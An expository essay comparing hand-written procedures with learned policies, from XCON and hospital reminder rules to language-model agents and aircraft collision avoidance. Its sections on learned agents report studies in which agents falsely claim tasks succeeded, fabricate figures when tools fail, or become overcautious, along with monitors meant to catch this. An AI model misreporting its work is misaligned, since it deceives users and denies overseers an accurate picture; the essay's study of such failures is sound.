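Sometimes no one wrote a method for the case. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes a common kind of program that uses rules supplied by specialists and relies mostly on "canned problem-solving tactics" instead of first principles. Programs that reasoned from first principles were usually too slow for practical use. A canned rule keeps the expert's conclusion but may leave out the reason for it. The two-mile limit on walking might exist because the traveler tires easily or because walking takes too long, and the planner cannot tell from the number alone whether 2.1 miles would be acceptable.

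*The DARPA High-Performance Knowledge Bases Project* (Cohen, Schrag and colleagues, 1998) cites Lenat and Feigenbaum's hypothesis that intelligent performance often requires falling back on more general knowledge. It adds that people often accept a roughly correct answer when the alternative is no answer. The travel planner has no general knowledge about walking, so it returns failure.

In other cases a method exists but leaves out a condition. Suppose the traveler with $20 calls a taxi and it never comes. The plan is still valid by the planner's standard, but its next step is to ride in a taxi that isn't there. If the software checks for the taxi first, it will stop. Otherwise it will carry on as if the ride had happened.

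The author could add a condition that taxis are running that day. The driver might still have a flat tire, go to the wrong street or pick up somebody else. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the qualification problem: nobody can list everything that has to be true for an action to succeed in the real world. He proposed that programs assume nothing abnormal is going on unless they have a reason to think otherwise. The operator would then look like this:

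```
operator call-taxi(a, x)
    needs:      no known reason why a taxi would not reach x
    effect:     the taxi is at x
```

This keeps the operator short, but an author still has to list which facts count as reasons, and the planner will miss any obstacle not on that list. The operator also becomes harder to understand on its own. If someone records a taxi strike in another file, the planner will stop producing taxi trips even though the travel methods haven't changed.

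Beard and colleagues try to detect trouble without listing its causes. In one example, a simulated aircraft flies an oval pattern around a fixed point. Extra rules check whether it is close enough to the point, whether it is approaching the correct end of the oval and whether it is taking unreasonably long. The traveler could use a similar rule that reports a problem if no taxi has come within fifteen minutes, whatever the reason.

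When a check fails, the agent first tries recovery actions that an author has suggested, such as turning toward the point. If none of them works, it tries other actions by trial and error. This makes the agent less brittle, but while a reader of the rules can predict the suggested recoveries fairly well, they can't do the same for the trial and error.

Procedures can also become outdated. If the taxi company raises its starting charge from $1.50 to $3.00, the planner will send a traveler with $6 on an eight-mile ride that now costs $7. *The maintenance of legal knowledge based systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) says that legislators amend and repeal laws at unpredictable intervals, and that the resulting upkeep has limited the practical use of legal rule systems. *Managing Expert Systems* (Weitz, 1990) gives the example of a program that diagnoses faults in a large machine. The program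 needs updating when the manufacturer brings out new models or changes parts, and when an aging machine develops faults nobody has seen before.

### The upkeep of XCON

One of the best-known records of such upkeep comes from Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer whose customers could choose from a wide range of components. Some orders contained incompatible parts or lacked essential ones. The program R1, which Digital called XCON, corrected orders and drew diagrams showing how to arrange the 90 or so components of a typical system. Its developer, McDermott, writes in *The Formative Years* that Digital's factories had used it regularly since January 1980. Each rule had a condition and an action, and the program repeatedly applied a rule whose condition matched the partly finished configuration.

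XCON had about 750 rules when Digital received it in 1980, about 1,000 a year or so later, and 2,500 by the time Polit, who worked at the company, wrote *R1 And Beyond*. In November 1983 it had about 3,300 rules and 5,500 component descriptions, according to KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, which retells a 1984 paper by Bachant and McDermott. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that by 1987 there were 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year. That is about twelve rules every working day. The paper calls the program's performance satisfactory but says the program was becoming increasingly hard to change. Digital therefore developed a new rule language, RIME, and began writing a successor in it.

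The maintainers also needed a lot of training. Digital's first maintenance group consisted mostly of engineers who were not AI specialists, and none of them knew the programming language. They needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon University, before they could take over. When Digital added a second program to help salespeople prepare orders, the XCON maintainers had no time for it, so the company had to train more people. It eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thinks maintenance is probably the largest cost of such a system.

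Digital had good reasons to pay for all this. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of lecture notes from Middlesex University, reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy and was saving an estimated $25 million a year. A course text from the University of Auckland says that Digital put the savings at around $40 million. If the accuracy figure applied to all 80,000 orders, between 1,600 and 4,000 of them contained mistakes. That may have been an excellent result for a factory where people had previously checked each order, but the written rules did not eliminate errors.

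Growth also made XCON harder to understand. The Auckland text illustrates the "mind-numbing triviality" of the system's decisions with a single rule about whether a particular disk drive fits into a cabinet. A patient reader can follow one such rule, but any rule can change the partly finished configuration and so affect which rules apply next. With 750 rules there are about 280,000 pairs that might affect each other, and with 6,200 there are about 19 million. A maintainer has to know which of these pairs interact, although most do not.

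Beard and colleagues mention a common perception that models of human performance are "opaque to inspection", a complaint people more often make about neural networks. They chose TacAir-Soar, which had more than 7,500 rules by then, as the test case for their remedy. A manager can read the shop's refund rules in a few minutes, but nobody could read 6,200 rules that quickly, and twelve of them would have changed by the next day.

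### What people do with procedures

Some authors never expected written procedures to cover the whole job. Nau and colleagues say that standard operating procedures "won't suffice" for detailed evacuation plans.

Research on human work points to a similar limit. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerized help system for the first time. The system chose each instruction by comparing a few signals, such as a button press or an opened cover, with a stored plan for the job. It couldn't hear the users or see what they were looking at. If they misunderstood an instruction but did something that fitted the plan, the system continued, and neither the users nor the system could easily identify what had gone wrong.

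Suchman argues that people use plans as a resource and that plans don't fully determine how people act. A canoeist may study the rapids and choose a route, but once in the water, they respond to the current with skills that were never part of the plan.

In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (2003), the safety researcher Sidney Dekker describes two ways people can go wrong with procedures. They can stick to a procedure when the situation calls for something else, or they can depart from it without knowing enough about the situation and make things worse. They may be blamed for inflexibility in the first case and for breaking the rules in the second. Dekker concludes that organizations should find out why actual work differs from written procedures and help people judge better when to adapt.

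One of his examples is Swissair Flight 111, whose pilots noticed smoke in 1998 and worked through their checklists while preparing to land at Halifax. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 229 people on board. Canadian investigators found that even if the pilots had abandoned the checklists and descended immediately, they would not have reached the runway in time. It can be hard to tell, even years later, whether adapting would have helped.

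An organization's standard operating procedures usually work because employees fill in what the text leaves out. If the refund rules require a photograph, an employee will understand that it must show the item being refunded. Ten years of successful use by employees is therefore weak evidence that the same text would work as a complete set of instructions for a program.

A program that strictly follows a procedure is mainly at risk of Dekker's first failure, which is not adapting when the situation requires it. A language-model agent is better equipped to adapt, and might well call another taxi company even if no one has written a method for that. But it can also adapt badly, for instance by calling the second company when the first taxi is around the corner, so that the traveler has to pay both drivers. Human operators at least have some experience of the place they work in and can often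 see what is happening around them.

### Keeping the task narrow and calling a person

Using written procedures only for narrow tasks reduces the number of situations their writers have to foresee, but it does not stop those situations from changing. Weitz recommends expert systems for limited fields and for tasks that take a specialist between a few minutes and a few hours, and advises against them where common sense is needed. XCON's task was narrow by this standard, yet about half its rules changed every year as the product line changed.

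Another option is to pass difficult cases to a person, as the refund program does with any request its rules don't cover. If that happens to 5% of the shop's 10,000 monthly claims, employees have 500 cases to decide, which may be acceptable. According to KubeDojo, Digital also kept people involved by having staff who used to configure orders review XCON's output and report its mistakes.

A fallback works only if the program detects that a case is unusual. A photograph of somebody else's broken kettle meets every condition, so the program pays without triggering the fallback.

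### Cheap drafts and expensive checks

The newest reply is that language models have made procedures quick to write. In 1990, Weitz estimated that turning a large expert system from a prototype into a working system typically took person-years. A language model can turn a shop's policy documents into draft rules within minutes, and can revise a taxi company's rules just as quickly when its fares change. It can also draft procedures from records of what agents have done.

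*Planetarium* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025) shows how such drafts can go wrong. It tested how well language models translate plain-English descriptions of planning problems into a formal language that planners can read. About 96% of the drafts by OpenAI's GPT-4o followed the rules of the language, and about 94% described a problem that a planner could solve, but only about a quarter matched the original description. Roughly 70% of the drafts were solvable but wrong, so checking only whether a planner could solve them would have missed most of the mistakes. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do much better.

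The researchers could detect these errors because they already had a correct version of each problem and wrote a program to compare the two. A shop that asks for a new refund procedure has no correct version, only a manager who knows roughly what the procedure should do and would recognize many mistakes on seeing them. Drafting the procedure takes one pass through the organization's documents, while checking it also involves everything employees know but never wrote down.

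KubeDojo reports that before XCON went into use, its developers found that experts had trouble listing exceptions in advance but noticed them when they saw a faulty configuration. So in late 1979, six experts examined XCON's results for 50 orders, at one to two hours per order. The developers corrected the rules the experts found fault with and ran the same orders again.

Even if all 50 orders had then come out right, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 6%. That bound requires a fresh sample, and the developers had already used these orders to fix the rules. Writing the rules faster would not have shortened the experts' part of the work much.

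Software can also make some of the checking faster. The shop could run its old and new procedures on last year's claims and show the manager only the claims where the outcomes differ. If there are 40 of these out of 120,000, the manager can read them all in an afternoon. The shop could also use a second language model to look for unusual requests that the draft handles badly, although it may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the draft. Even with both checks, the manager still has to decide what to do about any kind of claim the shop has never considered, and make sure the procedure reflects that decision.

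## Failures that announce themselves and failures that do not

Some faults will get through however carefully a manager checks a procedure, and the damage they do depends partly on how soon somebody notices them. A failure is loud if the system reports it or stops because of it, and silent if the system continues without reporting a problem. A common view is that authored agents fail loudly because they halt when no rule applies, while learned agents fail silently because they always produce some plausible next action.

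Authored agents sometimes report their failures. The HTN planner returned failure when the traveler had only $5, and the Remote Agent aborted an engine startup it could not confirm. But authored agents have also failed silently for years, and learned agents often report that they are stuck.

### Written rules that stopped working

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used written rules to remind clinicians of tests and treatments. One rule recommended a yearly thyroid test for patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) report in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* that one of them found the fault by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the reminder, when it failed to appear for test patients who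 should have triggered it.

Patients already taking amiodarone kept the old code, so the rule still worked for them. Patients who started later were not due a reminder for a year. After that, the number of reminders fell slowly as new patients replaced earlier ones. The researchers estimate that about 9,800 of some 33,300 expected reminders never appeared.

They then graphed the output of all 201 active rules and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had failed for 850 days. Somebody had added conditions on sex and smoking status, apparently by accident, without specifying which values should match. The software treated both conditions as false for every child. It failed to issue about 177,000 reminders, although several could have been for the same child. A smoking condition in a rule for toddlers would have looked odd to anyone who opened the file, but nobody had a reason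 to open it. The manual change log had no entry for the edit and the automatic log was faulty, so the team had to restore old backup tapes to find out what happened.

Two other faults at the same hospital were easy to notice. After a software upgrade, the record of a healthy two-month-old boy showed recommendations for mammograms and cholesterol tests, and many users complained immediately. In the other case, a drug database stopped listing any drugs as antiplatelets, so clinicians got reminders to prescribe drugs such as aspirin to heart patients already taking them. Clinicians can see that an unwanted reminder is wrong, but when no reminder appears, they can't tell whether the system failed or the patient didn't need one.

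Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, and 27 had experienced at least one such malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users and only nine from ongoing testing. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, and silent faults are probably underrepresented because users rarely report that a reminder failed to appear. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine more cases from various organizations, again with both missing and unwanted alerts.

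Ordinary software can report or silently ignore the same mistake, depending on how its programmers wrote it. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent queries with plausible but wrong filter names to 15 public research databases. Five rejected them with an error. Each of the other ten ignored at least one wrong name and returned the count for the whole collection, which was up to 691 times too large.

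### Helicopter pilots who did not notice

In the 1990s, researchers built teams of simulated helicopter pilots that followed written plans, each with conditions for starting and ending it. *The Role of Agent-Modeling in Agent Robustness* (Kaminka, Tambe and Hopper, 1998) describes a mission in which three helicopters were to fly to a landmark, where two attackers would land while a scout went ahead. One attacker's sensor missed the landmark, so it flew on toward the enemy with the scout. It could see that the other attacker had landed, but it had no rule for inferring anything from that. On another mission, one pilot never received its orders and hovered at the base while its teammates left.

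The researchers collected dozens of such reports in three years. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2011) reports that the agents involved did not detect the failure in any of these cases, but human observers usually noticed quickly. A person who sees one helicopter land and another fly on can tell that something is wrong without knowing the plan.

### Learned agents that report success

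Language-model agents, whose policies are learned, sometimes report work they haven't done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analyzed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations handled by eight families of models, and the agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 36% of these failures, or about 6% of all conversations, the agent falsely claimed success in its closing message, for example by saying it had issued a refund when it hadn't. In 44% of the failures, the agent admitted that it couldn't finish or transferred the customer, and the rest were ambiguous.

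False claims made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Both models are now well behind the best available.

How an agent fails also depends on how its tools fail. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks and deliberately broke one of the tools each task needed. Across 2,100 runs, the agents found the right answer in 46%, admitted failure or gave no result in 37%, and asserted something wrong or unsupported in 17%. Such fabrications occurred in 15% of runs when a tool denied permission and in 38% when it returned part of the data without an error message. In one run, an agent added up half the rows of a sales file and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750.

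To confirm the cause, the researchers kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16% when it returned an explicit refusal, so the error message made them more likely to fail visibly.

Authored and learned parts can also produce a silent failure together. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. In one incident, a malformed character made a request fail, and a script saved the error messages where a language model would read them as research notes. The model turned them into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the system sent it to the user as a routine update. The most important repair was a tiny script change that kept error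 messages out of the notes.

Wu counted 22 incidents with a silent phase over eight weeks, and only four involved fabrication. Most of the others came from ordinary code and operations, including a scheduled job that nobody had switched on and a backup that failed for 60 days. Many of the silent failures therefore came from the explicitly written parts of the system, even though it was built around language models.

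An agent can also fail silently without making any false claim. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin kept playing skillfully, and only someone who knew the coin was the goal could tell they had failed.

### Getting a learned agent to stop

A developer can have an agent abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or act, whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold should reduce risk (the share of answers that are wrong), but it also reduces coverage (the share of requests that get an answer). Abstention helps only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong.

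Dip and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on a database that silently mishandled queries. Asked to count the records that matched several conditions, the models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. When warned that the result had failed a check, they stated an average confidence of 0.43, compared with 1.00 on runs without faults. They usually reported the number anyway, and 70.1% of runs still ended with a wrong count.

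Agents abstained much more often when the prompt also allowed them to answer that the count could not be determined. Wrong counts then fell to 18.2%, though individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. Allowing abstention without a warning barely helped. The most reliable arrangement left the decision to the surrounding software instead of the model. The software withheld any count that failed the check, and only 1.7% of runs ended with a wrong one.

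Withholding answers made the agents more reliable, but they answered fewer tasks. If a quarter of all tasks had faults, the unprotected agents would answer 90% of tasks, and 24.6% of those answers would be wrong. With withholding, they would answer 67%, and 3.3% of those answers would be wrong. Some models can also become too cautious. When three more capable models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family were told to run the check themselves, wrong counts fell to 4.5%, but correct answers on tasks without faults fell from 92.1% to 20.4%.

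Another approach is to stop when an input looks unfamiliar. A program can learn what normal tool results look like, such as which fields they contain and how the values relate, and flag anything different. In the counting tests, such a program flagged 3.5% of faulty runs and 6.2% of clean ones, so it was no use for identifying faulty runs. It might catch a word where a number belongs, but a wrong count usually looks like an ordinary number.

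### Comparing events with expectations

Each of these failures was noticeable only if a person or program compared what had happened with an explicit expectation. Clinicians knew that baby boys don't need mammograms. Controllers noticed the Remote Agent's blocked executive because a planned command was missing. At the hospital, nobody had written down how many lead reminders to expect each day, so a drop to zero went unnoticed. Authored procedures have an advantage here because their conditions already include some expectations, though only those the author thought to check. With a learned policy, developers have to add such expectations around it.

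Nielsen, Beard and Lisse (2003), in *Causal Models and Learning for Robust Human Behavior Models*, recommend that a simulated aircraft confirm the effect of every command. If it is ordered to turn, it should check that its heading is changing and ends up where it should. Similar checks help language-model agents. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that operate computer-aided design software. Agents working in a single pass claimed to be done in 153 of 156 attempts, and 64% of those claims were right. When agents measured their work first, they claimed success in about 81% of attempts, and 96% of those claims were right.

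A check can detect a wrong answer even if nobody knows the right one. Suppose the refund shop has 120 claims from January, 30 of them for cracked items. An agent requests the number of cracked items in January, but the database ignores the "cracked" filter and returns 120. The software around the agent then requests the number of January claims that are *not* for cracked items, and the number of all January claims. A working database would return 30, 90 and 120, and the first two would add up to the third. This one returns 120 each time, so the first two add up to 240 instead of 120, and the software withholds the answer.

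Dip and colleagues used this check to get the 1.7% figure. It misses any error that leaves the sum intact, such as a database that counts "cracker" as a match for "cracked" in both queries. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5% on six kinds of fault that the researchers devised afterwards. The check can also raise a false alarm if a new claim arrives between queries.

A check also can't enforce a requirement it doesn't include. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of language-model agents and confirmed 170 silent failures, in which code passed its tests but did not meet security requirements.

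A monitor is a separate program or model that watches the agent's work. Kaynar and colleagues built one that gave the agent advice after errors and checked whether the figures in its final answer appeared in the tools' outputs or followed from them. Fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs. When the agent received only partial data, they fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because the wrong totals followed from the rows it had. An earlier version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

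Language-model judges seem to miss false claims of success partly because a confident closing message sways them. In Advani's tests, the best judge found 13% of the false claims when it could flag one conversation in ten. A much simpler classifier, based on the words and phrases used, found 72%, although half of its flags were false alarms. It did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse.

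False alarms are a bigger problem when faults are rare. In the database tests, a judge given the results of the counting check flagged 82.4% of faulty runs and 13.9% of clean ones. If one run in a hundred were faulty, 10,000 runs would give about 82 correct flags and 1,376 false alarms. With 94% of the flags wrong, employees might well stop reading them.

**Timeouts.** A timeout treats a long lack of progress as failure. One of the checks that Beard and colleagues added to TacAir-Soar works this way. Such a rule would have caught the helicopter hovering at its base, but it would miss an agent that quickly finishes the wrong job. If the limit is short, tasks that are slow but going well set off false alarms. A longer limit delays the detection of real failures.

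**Comparison between agents.** Kaminka and colleagues gave one helicopter pilot a program that inferred its teammates' plans from their movements and compared them with its own. An attacker that missed the landmark could work out that its landed teammate had switched to the waiting plan. Because the team was supposed to follow one plan, the attacker could conclude that the landmark had come into view and land too. The researchers tested every combination of pilots missing the landmark, with the monitoring pilot as either scout or attacker. Fourteen of the 16 runs contained a failure, and the program resolved 11.

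Movements can be ambiguous, because a helicopter might also land on orders from headquarters. A monitor that assumes the team agrees whenever the movements are consistent with agreement avoids false alarms but misses some failures, while one that assumes disagreement whenever possible catches every failure but raises false alarms. Kaminka and Tambe prove that a single monitor cannot avoid both problems in general, but that several key team members monitoring one another can, under certain conditions.

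Comparing the agents' plans doesn't help if all the agents are wrong in the same way. If the scout never finds the enemy, all three pilots keep following the waiting plan, and their plans still match. A timeout would catch this. At the hospital, comparing rules with one another would have exposed the fault in the lead reminders, because the reminders for one-, three- and four-year-olds kept appearing normally.

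An organization can also test the agent every night with a case whose answer is known. The hospital demonstration that exposed the amiodarone fault was in effect such a test. But a test patient created before November 2009 would have kept the old drug code, so the test would have continued to pass. Test cases should therefore be entered the same way as new real cases. Wright and colleagues recommend testing in the live system after every rule change and major upgrade, and covering even the rules that nobody meant to change. A test case may raise a false alarm if its expected answer is out of date.

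Tests can fail silently too. Wu's system had 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks. For months, 67 of those checks ran an empty piece of code and passed every time. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which failed to detect the break. People found about 70% of the silent incidents by noticing something odd in the system's output. That share is high partly because Wu excluded faults that the tests caught before they became silent incidents.

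### Harm from slow detection

A simple formula shows how much detection time matters:

harm per year = failures per year × harm per hour × hours until detection

Suppose the shop's written refund program develops one fault a year and a language-model agent develops ten. Each fault costs $50 an hour in wrong decisions until someone finds it and switches the system off. The program's faults go unnoticed for 30 days, while a daily review of the agent's decisions catches its faults within eight hours.

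| | Written program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per year | 1 | 10 |
| Harm per hour | $50 | $50 |
| Hours until detection | 720 | 8 |
| Harm per year | $36,000 | $4,000 |

The agent fails ten times as often as the written program but does a ninth of the harm. At these failure rates, it does less harm as long as the shop finds the agent's faults in under 72 hours. But the shop could also test the written program every night. If that reduced detection time to 24 hours, the program would do only $1,200 of harm a year and be the better choice again. If the tests raised twenty false alarms a day, though, investigating them at $5 each would cost $36,500 a year, which is more than the tests save.

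In one real case, the hospital's lead rule missed about 208 reminders a day for 850 days. If a nightly test had limited each failure to one day, ten failures would have caused about 2,080 missed reminders, just over 1% of the actual total.

Detecting a failure ends the harm only if someone can then fix it. Users reported the unwanted antiplatelet reminders almost immediately, but the fault lasted 19 days because the hospital's teams had trouble finding the cause. For such cases, the formula should count the hours until the failure stops. With silent failures, detection usually takes most of that time. Wu estimates that detection took ten to a hundred times as long as repair.

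The formula also holds only if harm builds up steadily. If an agent deletes the only copy of a database or sends $10,000 to a thief, most of the harm happens at once, and an alarm a minute later may not help. The shop has to prevent such actions, for example with the $100 limit in its payment software.

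## Comparisons in aircraft collision avoidance and automated driving

Engineers have built aircraft collision avoidance systems both from hand-written rules and by computer optimization. In automated driving, researchers have run rule-based and learned planners through the same tests. Both fields therefore allow a side-by-side comparison of the two approaches, which was missing for spacecraft and simulated pilots.

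### The written rules of TCAS II

Large passenger aircraft carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells pilots to climb or descend if a collision seems likely. In simplified form, its rules work like this:

```
project both aircraft along straight lines
if they will soon pass too close to each other:
    direction = climb or descend, whichever gives more vertical separation
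    for each advisory in that direction, weakest first:
        if it gives the required separation: issue it and stop
```

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which descending is the better direction and the rules require 400 feet of separation. Limiting the climb or leveling off would not provide that separation. Descending at 1,500 feet per minute would, so TCAS issues that advisory rather than the stronger one to descend at 2,500 feet per minute. TCAS's projections assume that the pilot reacts after five seconds.

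The full logic contains many more rules, which handle noisy sensors and multiple intruders and determine when to strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory. According to Katz and colleagues, changing any of these rules can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so even small edits need extensive analysis.

In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. TCAS had issued a climb advisory to one crew and a descend advisory to the other, but the first crew descended on a controller's instructions. Reversing the second crew's advisory would have prevented the collision, but TCAS's rules did not allow it. Engineers later changed the reversal logic. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) describes this change for pilots, along with a simpler one. The spoken advisory "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" always meant to reduce the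 rate of climb or descent, but some pilots increased it, so version 7.1 replaces the phrase with "Level off, level off".

### How ACAS X fills in a table of costs

The intended successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules for choosing an advisory with a large table. For each situation, the table gives every available advisory a number for how bad its outcome is expected to be, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest number. In the version for airliners, ACAS Xa, a situation is defined by the difference in altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are dangerously close horizontally.

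Engineers write a model of how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, and they set a large penalty for a near collision and small penalties for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer then uses dynamic programming, working backward from the moment of possible collision.

Suppose that a collision costs 1,000 and an advisory costs 1, and divide the sky into horizontal layers. Without an advisory, the aircraft stays in its layer 80% of the time and drifts one layer up or down 10% of the time each. After a "climb" advisory, it rises one layer 80% of the time, two layers 10% of the time and not at all 10% of the time. "Descend" is the mirror image. One step before the aircraft meet, the expected costs are:

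| Position relative to the intruder | No advisory | Climb | Descend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same layer | 800 | 101 | 101 |
| One layer above | 100 | 1 | 801 |
| Two layers above | 0 | 1 | 101 |

The computer keeps the lowest cost in each row (101, 1 and 0) and uses those figures to calculate the costs one step earlier. In the same layer, waiting then costs 0.8 × 101 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 81, while climbing costs 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 101 = 11.9. The computer repeats this for every situation and every step.

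During a flight, the system accounts for imprecise sensors by averaging costs over the aircraft's possible positions. If the aircraft is equally likely to be one or two layers above the intruder, the expected cost at the last step before they meet is 50 for no advisory and 1 for climbing.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that computing an early version of the real table took about ten minutes on a desktop computer. The computer optimizes the tables against a model rather than learning them from flights, although The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, describes them as the product of machine learning. Developers used nine months of US radar tracks to build realistic encounters for testing. People wrote the goals and assumptions of ACAS X in readable form, and the computer derived the behavior from them,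 so ACAS X is neither an authored procedure nor a learned policy in the usual sense.

### Fewer alerts, with one exception

Kochenderfer and colleagues, whose laboratory helped develop both systems, compared them in simulation. A system's risk ratio is the probability of a near midair collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A near midair collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

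| | TCAS II | ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.0896 | 0.0480 |
| Advisories when aircraft pass safely 500 feet apart vertically | 42,079 | 18,598 |
| Advisories when aircraft pass safely 1,000 feet apart vertically | 2,023 | 444 |
| Advisories on parallel runway approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 |

ACAS X cut the remaining risk by about 46% and issued 40% fewer alerts overall. The Air Current gives more recent figures of 20% less collision risk and 65% fewer nuisance alerts. Developers spent 15 months adjusting the balance between safety and alerts, which may explain some of the difference.

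ACAS X did worse on parallel approaches because the model used to compute its table did not include them. The developers could trace the fault to this omission, although a reader could not have spotted it from any single number in the table. To fix such a fault, developers have to change the model or the costs, compute a new table and test everything again. They have since designed a variant, ACAS Xo, for operations such as parallel approaches.

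### Forecasting the advisory

Looking up an advisory in the table is easier than predicting it from general expertise. When developers plotted a simplified version of the table, people who had worked on TCAS for years were surprised by a notch in the graph. If the intruder was at nearly the same altitude and still some distance away, the best action was to wait, whereas at slightly different altitudes it was to alert. Waiting makes sense because a few more seconds may show which aircraft will end up higher, and an early guess might have to be reversed. But the experts understood this only after seeing the plot. Nobody seems to have tested whether pilots or engineers predict ACAS X's advisories better or worse than those of TCAS.

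The advisory's effect depends on whether pilots follow it. The Air Current reports an FAA estimate that only 65% of them comply with instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend.

Neither TCAS nor ACAS Xa issues instructions to climb or descend when an aircraft is less than 1,000 feet above the ground, and this written limit produces some of their most predictable behavior. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided at about 300 feet near Washington, D.C., killing 67 people. TCAS warned the airliner's crew of traffic 19 seconds before impact but, as its rules required, gave no instruction. The limit dates from a time when transponders could not distinguish an aircraft in flight from one waiting on the ground. Engineers kept it in ACAS Xa so that the two systems would behave alike for crews, and US accident investigators have asked the FAA to study lowering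 it.

### Checking 649 billion situations

The table is far too large to read, but a computer can check it. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) defines a "safe region" for each advisory, meaning the positions and speeds from which following that advisory cannot lead to a near collision. It then gives a proof, with each step checked by software, that no near collision can occur if the aircraft start in a safe region and every new advisory is also safe when the system issues it.

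The theorem reduced checking whether an advisory was safe to simple arithmetic, so the researchers could apply it to all 648,591,384,375 grid points of a development version. Assuming pilots took three seconds to react, the table's advisory either was safe or could not be improved on at 97.7% of the points. At the other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, a different advisory would have been provably safer.

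In one of these cases, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. Another, 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet ahead, is descending at the same rate. If neither pilot reacts, the aircraft pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds and are about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they meet horizontally ten seconds later. The table's advisory was "Do not climb", but a pilot who followed it by leveling off at once would pass within 67 feet of the other aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing, which the developers began improving.

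The 2.3% is not a collision rate, because the grid gives rare situations as much weight as common ones, and in many of the cases ACAS X would have corrected itself with a later advisory. The check could also miss dangerous advisories, because the proof assumes perfect sensors and aircraft that never turn, and it leaves out last-minute adjustments to the costs, such as those for nearby ground. The check also did not cover situations between grid points, where the system blends neighboring values and can favor an advisory that is not the best at any of the surrounding points. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the same safety theorem to test a method for carrying a proof over to a revised model.

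Jeannin and colleagues suggested adding the safe regions to ACAS X, so that software would replace any advisory that failed the test. The table would still be unreadable, but its advisories would have to stay within limits that people can read, much like the shop's $100 cap on refunds.

Other methods need no access to the rules or the table. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a program that controls the simulated environment and learns to cause near collisions. It earns a reward for each near collision and a larger total if the events leading to it are likely, so it looks for the most likely failures. Another version runs two systems in parallel and searches for encounters that only one of them handles badly. Neither version can show that a system has no remaining faults.

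### From a table to a neural network

Researchers have also trained neural networks to reproduce ACAS X tables in less memory. A network only approximates the table, so its advisory might differ from the table's in some situations. Its parameters are also no easier to read than a language model's.

Researchers could still prove properties of these networks. Katz and colleagues give the example of checking that a network always recommends an upward maneuver when both aircraft are flying level and the intruder is below. A verification program covers every combination of inputs that fits this description. The ACAS X networks were among the first applications of neural network verification.

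The method works here partly because the inputs are a few numbers with clear physical meanings. "The intruder is below" is a simple condition on one of those numbers, but there is no such definition of "the customer is lying about the kettle" in terms of the tokens a language model receives.

### Still waiting for passengers

ACAS Xa does not yet have an airline record to compare with that of TCAS. The FAA approved a technical standard for it in 2020 and stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022, but by September 2023 no manufacturer had applied to certify an ACAS Xa unit, according to Maggard's *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023). EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) explains that European rules accept either system.

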